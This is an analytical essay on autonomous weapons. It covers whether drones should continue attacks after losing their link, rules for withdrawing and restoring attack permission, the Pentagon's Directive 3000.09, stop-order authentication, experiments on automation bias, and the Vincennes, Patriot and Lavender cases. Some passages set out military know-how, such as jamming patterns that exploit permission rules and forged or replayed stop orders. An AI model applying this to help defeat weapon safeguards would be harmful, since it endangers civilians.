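If a wrong strike does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for *q* is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Suppose a correct strike is worth 1 point. If *q* is 3%, 100 attacks produce 97 points of benefit and 57 of harm, so continuing is worthwhile. If *q* is 8%, they produce 92 points of benefit and 152 of harm, so continuing is not worthwhile.

The threshold can be very different for other weapons. When a ship's gun fires at what appears to be an incoming missile, the benefit of a correct shot might be nine times the harm of a wrong one. The gun should then keep firing unless there is more than a 90% chance that the approval has lapsed.

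Stopping can also preserve some of the attack's benefit if the drone can return and attack later with a fresh approval. If it preserves half, the 5% threshold falls to 2.5%. A commander whose drones can fly home should therefore break off attacks at a lower threshold than one whose drones destroy themselves.

To use the formula, someone has to put a number on how civilian deaths weigh against a military gain, and people will disagree about that number. A strike that passes the test could still be unlawful. But the formula makes commanders state an assumption that would otherwise stay hidden in their choice of default.

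The chance that the approval no longer holds, *q*, rises with time because people and vehicles move. Suppose *q* is 2% when the operator marks a truck on a busy road, and rises by 3 percentage points a minute. A drone 15 seconds from impact should finish the attack, since *q* will still be below 3% when it hits. After a minute, *q* reaches 5%. If the drone waited ten minutes for its link and then attacked on the old approval, *q* would be 32%, far above the threshold.

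An enemy can raise *q* by keeping the link down for longer, by moving the target and leaving something else in its place, or by choosing which attacks to jam. Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 attacks the approval has lapsed before impact. The enemy jams 16 of those 20, because a strike on civilians would discredit the attacker, but only 196 of the other 980. Among the jammed attacks, *q* is then 16 ÷ 212, or about 7.5%, compared with 2% across all attacks. A commander who relied on the 2% figure would let the drones continue when they should stop.

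### Jamming can protect a target or remove the veto

If drones turn back or destroy themselves whenever they lose contact, an enemy can protect an ammunition depot by parking a jammer beside it, no matter how certain the drones' operators were about the target. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. A force whose weapons always abandoned their attacks when they lost contact would be at a serious disadvantage in such a war.

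If drones continue by default, jamming the link no longer saves the depot, but it removes the operator's veto. This helps the enemy most when the attack is a mistake. The enemy could wait until the drone has locked on to the wrong vehicle before switching on the jammer.

The choice of default therefore affects what an operator can infer from jamming. If drones stop when they lose contact, the enemy has a reason to jam attacks on its real equipment, so jamming is weak evidence that the target is genuine. If drones continue, an enemy who jams selectively has more reason to jam the mistaken attacks, as in the example of the 1,000 attacks. Both inferences are less reliable when jammers run all the time and affect everything in range, as many do.

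Requiring constant contact does not resolve the dilemma. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want field supervisors to keep real-time contact with a system and be able to halt it immediately. They do not specify what the system should do if an enemy breaks that contact.

A time limit is a possible compromise. The drone could finish an attack on a target that its operator had marked less than a minute earlier, but would otherwise break off, and it would never choose a new target. At 30 metres a second, a drone covers 1.8 kilometres in a minute, so the enemy would have to break the link at least that far from the target to save it. If the drone always broke off when it lost contact, breaking the link over the last 500 metres would be enough. With the jammer beside the target and the operator 10 kilometres away, the open-air formula for jamming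 implies that the enemy would need about 17 times as much power to break the link at the longer distance, which would also make the jammer easier to find and destroy.

The compromise works badly against an enemy who mostly jams mistaken attacks. In the example with 1,000 attacks, *q* was already above 5% among the jammed attacks, so even a one-minute limit would be too long.

### Oktenli's proposal: withdraw permission at once, restore it slowly

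A link can also come back for a few seconds and fail again. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addresses this in an August 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. Other writers had already argued that commanders should withdraw a weapon's authority to attack when its sensors or links become unreliable. Oktenli asks what should happen before the weapon gets that authority back, and argues that authority should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

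The proposal concerns the weapon's permission state, meaning what its software may do without new human input. If the link, the position estimate or the sensor picture fails, the software should immediately withdraw the permissions that depended on it. Before restoring them, it should require sustained good evidence, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these. Thermostats use a similar principle, called hysteresis. A heater that switches on at 18 degrees and off at 20 does not switch repeatedly around 19.

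Suppose an enemy jams a loitering munition for 25 seconds, stops for 5, and repeats the pattern for ten minutes. A symmetric rule restores permission to attack as soon as the signal clears, so the munition regains permission 20 times, for a total of 100 seconds. The enemy could ensure that only a decoy is in view during those gaps. Under a rule that requires 30 consecutive clear seconds, the munition never regains permission while this pattern lasts. If the software added up the gaps instead, it would restore permission after three minutes.

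Oktenli wants designers to specify, for each action, what must be true before the weapon may take it. Navigating might require only a sound position estimate, while attacking might also require a confirmed target and a check against a list of protected sites. Lawyers could then review these conditions before anyone used the weapon. He does not propose one number for every weapon, because a short-range defence system under mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a loitering munition near civilians.

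The restored permission would also be valid only while the evidence that justified it still holds. If a drone loses sight of a marked truck in smoke and then detects a similar one, the old approval should not carry over. The approval should also lapse if the software version or the navigation data changes before the attack.

Oktenli expects critics to object that an enemy will jam continuously to create a protected area. He replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors and links, and that leaving the weapon's authority unchanged "simply converts uncertainty into permission". A weapon that may not attack could still navigate, track a target, relay data or return. Some types of target could remain open to attack if several independent onboard sensors gave consistent readings. These options make the weapon more useful, but if it can only watch a depot, the depot stays protected until the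 army finds another way to attack it.

Slow recovery can even reduce the amount of jamming an enemy needs for this protection. An enemy who jammed for 1 second in every 30 would leave gaps of 29 seconds, so the munition would never regain permission. Over ten minutes, the jammer would transmit for 20 seconds. Under the symmetric rule, the same pattern would leave the munition free to attack for the other 580 seconds. Oktenli himself points out that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

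Fresh operator input is the best remedy. An attentive operator can check the video and renew the approval in a gap of 29 seconds, so the 30-second wait should apply only when the software restores permission without a person. In a gap of 5 seconds, an operator could rarely check the video and renew the approval responsibly, and the munition should remain unable to attack.

Oktenli reports no test of his rule, and no army appears to have published one. He evidently intends people to test it, since his earlier article from June 2026 called for an enforcement layer that "a test range can exercise". The nearest public evidence is a three-hour flight in April 2026 in which, according to the Lieber Institute, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched among three companies' autonomy software while it continued to manoeuvre. But the institute's account mentions no jamming, and changing the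 software that flies an aircraft is a different task from deciding when a weapon may attack again.

### Directive 3000.09 on lost contact

The Pentagon once had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required designers to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. The lost-link rule in Senator Schiff's bill closely resembles this requirement.

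The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not contain the sentence and has no rule specifically for lost contact. It requires weapons to complete attacks within time, area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

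A jammed weapon cannot get operator input, so it must stop if it can no longer stay within its limits. Losing contact does not by itself breach those limits, so a Harpy that is still within its assigned area and time period may continue without a link. Commanders who want a weapon to stop when jammed could make a working link one of its constraints, because the directive covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints".

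Dropping the 2012 sentence may have changed less than it seems. The sentence described weapons that could skip review by senior officials, so a design that didn't fit the description needed their approval but was not banned. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon can skip the review only if it has no mode intended to work autonomously. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, reads this in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as a clarification that weapons with an autonomous mode must go through review. An attack drone designed to start choosing its own targets after losing contact would therefore need senior approval under either version, but designers now have to work this out from the definitions instead of reading it in one sentence.

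Another change in 2023 does affect what happens when a link fails. The earlier version exempted supervised defensive weapons from the senior review only if they were in the same place as the people they defended, who could shut them down by hand. Scharre points out that the 2023 text removed this condition. If an enemy jams the link to a remote battery, there may be nobody close enough to switch it off.

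The directive's definitions partly fill this gap. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can end attacks before the damage becomes unacceptable, even "in the event of a weapon system failure", which includes failures caused by jamming. Read literally, this definition requires a remote battery to have either a second channel for stop orders or software that stops it when the link fails. But the Department of Defense also explains that minimising failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets", so it is hard to read the directive as requiring every weapon to stop when jammed.

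The rules on testing are more specific. The directive calls a weapon's status its "operating state" and uses a "state transition matrix" to describe how the weapon can move between states. The 2012 version required testers to examine every new or revised state. The 2023 version requires this only as the Pentagon's director of operational testing directs. A software update that shortened the recovery time from 30 clear seconds to 5 would probably change the matrix, but the director could decide it needed no further test of the whole system.

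According to the Modern War Institute article, a newer Pentagon testing manual, 5000.101, goes further. It requires testers to expose autonomous weapons to jamming that adapts to their signals, and to explore how the weapons behave when parts of them fail. Oktenli complains that neither document explicitly requires testers to record the weapon's permission state throughout an attack. Testers might therefore find that jamming did not fool the target-recognition software but miss that the weapon regained permission to fire too early.

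In June, President Trump ordered a yearly review of the directive, putting it on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS. Each review is a chance for the Pentagon to add an explicit rule on lost contact.

A Pentagon official says the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. If that is accurate, no American weapon that relies on AI keeps searching for targets on its own after losing contact, though senior officials could approve one that does so by default.

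### Why a stop order needs authentication

An enemy who can send a stop order that the weapon accepts can disarm it without jamming anything. If one order stops a whole group of drones, a single forged message could end a large attack. The weapon's software therefore has to authenticate each order by checking that it came from an authorised operator and that nobody has altered it.

A digital signature is one way for a drone to check that an order came from its operator. The operator's equipment holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to compute a signature for each order. The drone holds a matching public key, which its software can use to check signatures but not create them. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone therefore cannot use its key to forge orders. If the operator and all the drones shared one secret key, an enemy who captured a single drone could stop the rest by forging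 orders.

The enemy could also record a genuine stop order and transmit it again during the next attack. To prevent this, the operator's equipment can include the drone's identity and a serial number in each signed order, and the drone can reject any number it has already received. Serial numbers are safer than satellite time, which the enemy may be spoofing.

The directive requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity suited to the possible consequences of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". It does not specifically mention signatures or stop orders, but a forged stop order is clearly such interference, so a stop channel without authentication would be hard to reconcile with the directive.

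Authentication can make it harder for a genuine order to get through jamming, because a signature lengthens the message and the drone will reject the order if noise corrupts any part of it. Operators can reduce this risk by sending the order several times. Designers could also have the drone treat a garbled order as a loss of contact and follow its lost-link default. This would give the enemy little new power, since anyone who can send garbled messages on the control channel can probably jam it too.

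An order to resume an attack needs at least as much protection as an order to stop one. With *H* at 19 times *B*, a forged order to resume that causes a wrong strike does 19 times as much harm as a forged stop order that prevents a correct one. Signatures cannot prevent either if the enemy captures a control station with its private key still inside, because the forged orders will pass every check. Units can limit the damage by issuing new keys for each mission and using equipment that erases its keys if someone opens it.

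## Do reviewers catch the machine's errors? Evidence from experiments

A stop order helps only if the operator sees a reason to send it. Researchers have tested how often people notice that a machine is wrong, usually by showing them a picture or a proposed strike with advice from software and recording how they respond. Reviewers can err by accepting wrong advice, called automation bias, or by rejecting correct advice, called algorithm aversion. The results vary widely. West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about one case in twelve, while volunteers in another experiment changed most of the answers that a robot randomly disagreed with. Much of the difference probably depends on whether people could check the answer themselves, which an adversary tries to prevent.

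### Three earlier experiments

An early trial tested a simple decision aid for retargeting the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. More automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance, and there were signs of automation bias. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues examined whether time pressure makes such bias worse. Their planners had to match missiles to missions within set constraints and could use software to help. Under time pressure they used it significantly more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly. People in a hurry may therefore ask for more help without handing over the decision. The experiment did not test whether planners would catch a bad recommendation.

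Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, and Lauren Kahn tested far more people on a simpler task. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and practised five times with feedback. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

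Participants switched their answers after AI advice 23% of the time. About half of the recommendations would have agreed with their first answer, so they probably switched in nearly half of the cases where the advice contradicted them. The predicted rate of switching was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% among those with a middling background, and fell to 16% among those with the most. But switching was often the right thing to do, since half the advice was correct. The participants' mistakes also harmed no one.

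Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make people take the decision more seriously by reminding them that errors could kill children. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, disagreeing with them half the time regardless of who was right. They could then revise their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

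In the first experiment, 135 people reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, the reversal rate was 67.3% and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. A humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

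This deference was understandable, because with the symbol gone, participants had nothing to check, and nobody told them how often they or the robot had been right. In the second experiment, they rated the robot, on average, as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification, but it does show that people who get no feedback may fail to notice that an adviser is useless. Feedback is often scarce in war too, because a crew may never learn who was in the building it hit.

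### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer by looking carefully at the aircraft.

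The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the AI was right in about half of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill. The rates were probably higher among people who started with the right answer, because these estimates include people whose first answer was also wrong and who had nothing to switch.

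West Point teaches all its cadets about military technology and working with AI. Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the result, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The gap in automation bias remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, but the groups differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022, in nine countries. The cadets took it in 2025 for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it.

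Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. This is doubtful, because they count anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. They count 516 such rounds for the cadets, about as many as one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include cadets who had the right answer, learned that the AI agreed, and kept it. Otherwise, the figures would mean that cadets rejected almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues also warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI.

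### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

A much larger military study gives better evidence of aversion. For *Black Box Warfare*, published in July 2026, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a military targeting decision-support system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

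Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in the experiments, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. In the comparison he describes, participants did not trust software more than they trusted officers. But people can trust software less than they trust an officer and still approve most of what it proposes, including its mistakes. To find out how many errors reviewers catch, researchers would have to include proposals they know to be wrong and count how many of those the reviewers approve.

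People may also be more careful in an experiment than at work. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) raises this possibility because of reports that operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong.

Another possible explanation is that people trust a machine less on whether a strike is justified than on what the target is. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, found that participants often doubted a robot's moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the robot blindly, although people are not always aware of what has influenced them. Holbrook's robot, by contrast, gave an opinion about what an image had shown.

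If so, their caution would do little against deception, because decoys and false records cause targets to be misidentified. An officer who believes that a clinic is a command post may carefully weigh the harm to people nearby and still approve an attack on patients.

### Time pressure

Face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person, resembles target identification in that a reviewer can compare the software's answer with the picture. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025), people relied more on facial recognition software when they had less time. When the software was wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy, compared with their first answers, by 44.4% under high time pressure, 45.3% under medium and 31.1% under low.

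The differences between these three reductions were not statistically significant, but the software made only two errors at each level of pressure, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The result under low pressure matters more for rules such as ARI's five-second minimum, because most participants failed to overturn the software's errors even with the most time available. A minimum time may be necessary for review, but it does not make people use it to look for mistakes.

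*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reports that performance fell steeply in all of its face-matching experiments when the AI gave a wrong answer. Mistakes had no consequences, so participants may have been less careful than a soldier would be.

### Training, labels and explanations

Training does not eliminate automation bias, although the cadets' results are encouraging. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that a system's interface contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It recommends consistent design, and clear warnings to experienced users when an upgrade differs from what they know.

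A display can also describe how well the software has been tested, to help reviewers judge how far to trust it. In the survey of 9,000 people, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than 2 percentage points. Such descriptions affected the cadets more. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. Trusting such a label, like trusting a model card or certified rating, makes sense only if the tests covered what the enemy is doing.

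Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli experiments, they closed the gap between software and officers. One reader's summary describes these explanations as three items of source data. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model made people rely more on AI predictions, and much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong. Overall accuracy did not meaningfully change, and the people who received the most persuasive explanations did no better despite taking much longer to decide.

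A likely reason, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) draws from earlier research, is that people tend to believe a long, plausible explanation without checking its accuracy or logic. An explanation can also influence what evidence a reviewer looks for. Suppose software marks a truck as a rocket launcher and explains that it has long tubes on the back. The reviewer looks for tubes, finds them, and may not notice that men are unloading them beside a trench for a water main. Source data are probably more useful than an explanation, because a reviewer can compare them with other information.

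### Asking for a judgement first

Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) notes that this can reduce overreliance. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overreliance among people planning healthy meals. They suggest either giving reviewers time to deliberate before the advice appears or showing the advice only on request.

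Answering before seeing the machine's advice is not a complete remedy. Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all did so, yet most of Holbrook's participants still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Those who changed had been less confident in their first answers. Answering first seems to help people who have good evidence for their answer, but it helps much less when the evidence is poor.

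Targeting software also makes an independent first judgement difficult, because it usually selects which building or vehicle the reviewer looks at. An army could show the reviewer unlabelled footage of the place, mixed with footage of places the software had not selected. This would take more time and would suit a list of buildings better than a moving column.

No single form of support is likely to work for every task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the best form depended on the decision, and recommends measuring whether people recover from the AI's errors as well as how confident they feel. Confidence alone is a poor guide. Holbrook found that participants' confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100 when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

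These experiments mostly tested people one at a time, so they provide no direct evidence about the benefit of adding a second reviewer. That benefit would depend heavily on what the second reviewer could see.

### When one decoy fools both

Suppose targeting software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. If a reviewer misses 20% of these errors for reasons unrelated to what misled the software, 20 wrong strikes go ahead, and the error rate falls from 10% to 2% of proposals. But if the enemy caused all 100 errors with decoys that look just as real to a person, the reviewer may approve every one, which would leave the rate at 10%.

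Most wars would fall somewhere between the two. If *s* is the share of the machine's errors that also fool the reviewer for the same reason, then:

wrong strikes approved = machine errors × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × reviewer's miss rate)

If such decoys cause half of 100 errors, the reviewer approves all 50 of those and 20% of the other 50, for a total of 60. Three times as many wrong strikes go ahead as in the first case, even though the software makes no more errors and the reviewer is just as careful.

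A second reviewer who sees the same picture helps with ordinary mistakes but not with decoys. An independent source is one that the same deception does not affect, such as a thermal sensor when a decoy looks right only on video, or a scout who can see the vehicle from the ground. The table compares these options, assuming that a second reviewer also misses 20% of ordinary errors and that the independent source exposes 70% of the wrong proposals the first reviewer would have approved.

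| Cause of the 100 errors | Approved with one reviewer | Approved with two reviewers who see the same picture | Approved with one reviewer and an independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| Half ordinary mistakes, half decoys that fool people too | 60 | 52 | 18 |
| Decoys that fool people too | 100 | 100 | 30 |

An army that expects only ordinary mistakes might reasonably spend its money on a second reviewer, but one facing an enemy who uses good decoys would do much better to buy a different kind of sensor. A second camera on another drone is not an independent source if the decoy is a convincing painted model, nor is a second database if it copies its records from the first.

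Reviewers can also adopt the machine's errors, so that their judgement is no longer independent of it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people worked with an AI that consistently misclassified one kind of image. They kept making the same mistake after the researchers removed the AI, and their errors did not decline as they continued alone. An operator who has spent months with a targeting system may therefore have learned some of its errors, and switching the software off for a manual check would not immediately correct them.

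An adversary could also exploit a system's good record. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The adversary might save its best decoy until crews are used to approving correct proposals.

None of the experiments on aircraft, faces or the robot included an opponent who studied the reviewers and adapted. In the aircraft experiment, the wrong advice came at random, and in the easier rounds the picture still showed the evidence needed to check it. The harder rounds completely hid one distinguishing feature, which is closer to what an enemy would try to create. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their measure of automation bias because nobody could have checked the advice. The cadets' error rate of about 8% therefore comes only from rounds in which they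 had good evidence in front of them.

Real crews may do better than volunteers because they know their area, can question one another and can ask for another look. They may also do worse if they are tired, frightened or responsible for far more targets than volunteers see in a ten-round test. The experiments do not show which differences matter more, so using any of their error rates in a safety case for a real weapon would be unwise.

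### The cost of rejecting correct advice

An independent source also gives reviewers more reasons to refuse, and some of them will be wrong. Suppose the source casts doubt on 5% of the 900 correct proposals. In the case where decoys caused all the errors, it prevents 70 wrong strikes and blocks 45 correct ones. If a wrong strike does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, as in the earlier lost-link example, the harm prevented far outweighs the good lost. For the ship's gun, where a correct shot did nine times as much good as a wrong one did harm, the good lost would be almost six times the harm prevented.

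Rejecting correct advice that a target is civilian can also kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the USS Vincennes as an example, saying that its Aegis system had correctly identified an airliner but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Horowitz and Kahn point out that people become more distrustful after seeing a normally reliable system fail. An enemy could exploit this with a few obvious decoys, which might lead a crew to ignore good proposals. Telling the crew to trust the software more would make them more likely to be fooled by the next convincing decoy. A second sensor would let them check each proposal, so they would depend less on their general opinion of the software.

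## What happened when people supervised these systems in war

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes could not identify a type of aircraft. It accurately measured the airliner's position, speed and altitude, but people had to work out what the plane was. The official record therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues' claim that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner.

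### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes, an American cruiser, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's military also used. The ship's radar detected the plane almost at once, 47 nautical miles away. An operator checked for transponder signals and picked up a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had set his equipment to pick up signals from the airfield, and it did not follow the plane, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.

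The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the plane about four minutes before he fired. He planned to fire when it was 20 nautical miles away, but held back because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions he would expect from a fighter. He then gave most of his attention to the gunboats and a jammed gun. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, an operator reported that the plane was descending. It had been climbing since take-off, as shown on both the operator's own console and one directly in front of the senior air-defence officer, who passed the report to Rogers without checking it. The large screen Rogers was watching could not show altitude in real time. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, which had about 290 people on board.

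Rogers could have refused to fire until the last moment, because the missiles launched only when he turned a key. The plane was about 9 nautical miles away and closing at roughly 6 nautical miles a minute. An F-14 carrying bombs would have had to come within 2 nautical miles of the ship to attack, and that would have taken about another 70 seconds. But Crowe thought Rogers had to act before the plane came much closer than 10 nautical miles, to leave time for a second shot and to stay out of range of air-launched missiles.

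Navy doctors who studied the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress rejects information that does not fit what he expects. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-020-1* instead attributes the false report largely to the system's reuse of track numbers. In its account, Rogers asked about the plane by its original track number, 4474, but the computer had since given the airliner another number and assigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. That jet was descending, so the answer he received was correct for the jet but not for the airliner. This would help explain why three other people on watch also believed the airliner was descending, although it does not explain why nobody noticed the correct altitude on the consoles.

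An independent source can correct a mistake only if the person deciding hears from it in time. David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw on his own radar that the plane was climbing and correctly judged it to be an airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave Rogers a better picture. The control tower in Dubai also reported that the plane was not descending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

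Crowe asked the navy to consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest. He also wanted senior officers to confirm reports received just before firing that changed their understanding of the situation. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, ordered a correction to guidance that labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Under that guidance, the airliner would have been a suspect even without the false F-14 code.

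Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter either way. Crist gave the air-defence officer a letter of censure, and Crowe recommended withdrawing it. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for the deaths. He had at first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how the inquiry contradicted him on both points. Investigators could contradict him because the ship had recorded its radar data. If they had had only the crew's memories, they might have concluded that Rogers had fired at a diving aircraft.

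### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate sensor data. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, Patriot crews trusted software that twice misclassified allied aircraft as missiles. They shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

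MIT Technology Review explains that Patriot operators see icons representing the computer's conclusions, not the aircraft itself, and that the system sends friendly planes a coded signal they should answer to identify themselves. The board found that this identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. An operator could see a missile icon and get no friendly reply even when the aircraft was friendly.

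ARI's figure of less than ten seconds for the Tornado is probably too low. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry estimated in 2004 that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. It also thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have saved the aircraft, but the crew believed a missile was heading for their radar and would kill them if they didn't fire.

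In the second case, people may not have realised that they were authorising an attack. According to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer responded to a false ballistic missile track by ordering a battery to bring its launchers to the ready, meaning only to prepare. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board blamed the method of operation more than the operators. The procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained crews to trust the software, which would make sense in a heavy missile attack. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had lost some of the skills needed to track ordinary air traffic after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

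That training did not suit the war in Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three in ten would have been false. At one in 1,000, there would have been 41 false missiles, and a crew that fired at every missile icon would have attacked its own side about four times in five. Software that misidentifies very few aircraft can therefore still be wrong about most of the objects it labels as missiles.

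Even without jamming, a Patriot battery could also be, in the board's words, "very much alone". Other radars and command posts may have identified an aircraft as friendly, but the communication links and the software for matching tracks between radars were too weak to share this reliably. Some batteries had a poor connection even to their own battalion headquarters.

Published rates for these errors vary because people count them differently. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which matches two shootdowns out of eleven. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) reports attacks on friendly targets in three cases out of twelve. The third case probably involved a US fighter that a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked. According to Fox News, the fighter's pilot responded by bombing a radar. The pilot also had to judge a machine's signal, and mistook a friendly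 radar for an enemy one.

The board recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the identification system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. The army said in December 2004 that it had already modified hardware, software and tactics. The board had a reason not to ask for human approval of every engagement, because all nine engagements of enemy missiles appear to have succeeded and automation probably helped. More human control would have protected the Tornado, but it could lead to more deaths in a mass missile attack.

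### Lavender in Gaza

Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six of them in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and that early in the war it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. Often the only check was whether the target was a man.

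The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, because staff had checked a sample by hand. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been there by mistake. Checking that a target is male catches an error only when the phone or record belongs to a woman, so it does not protect a man whom the software has confused with someone else.

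The Israeli military rejects this account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It says the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack, and that analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law and Israeli directives.

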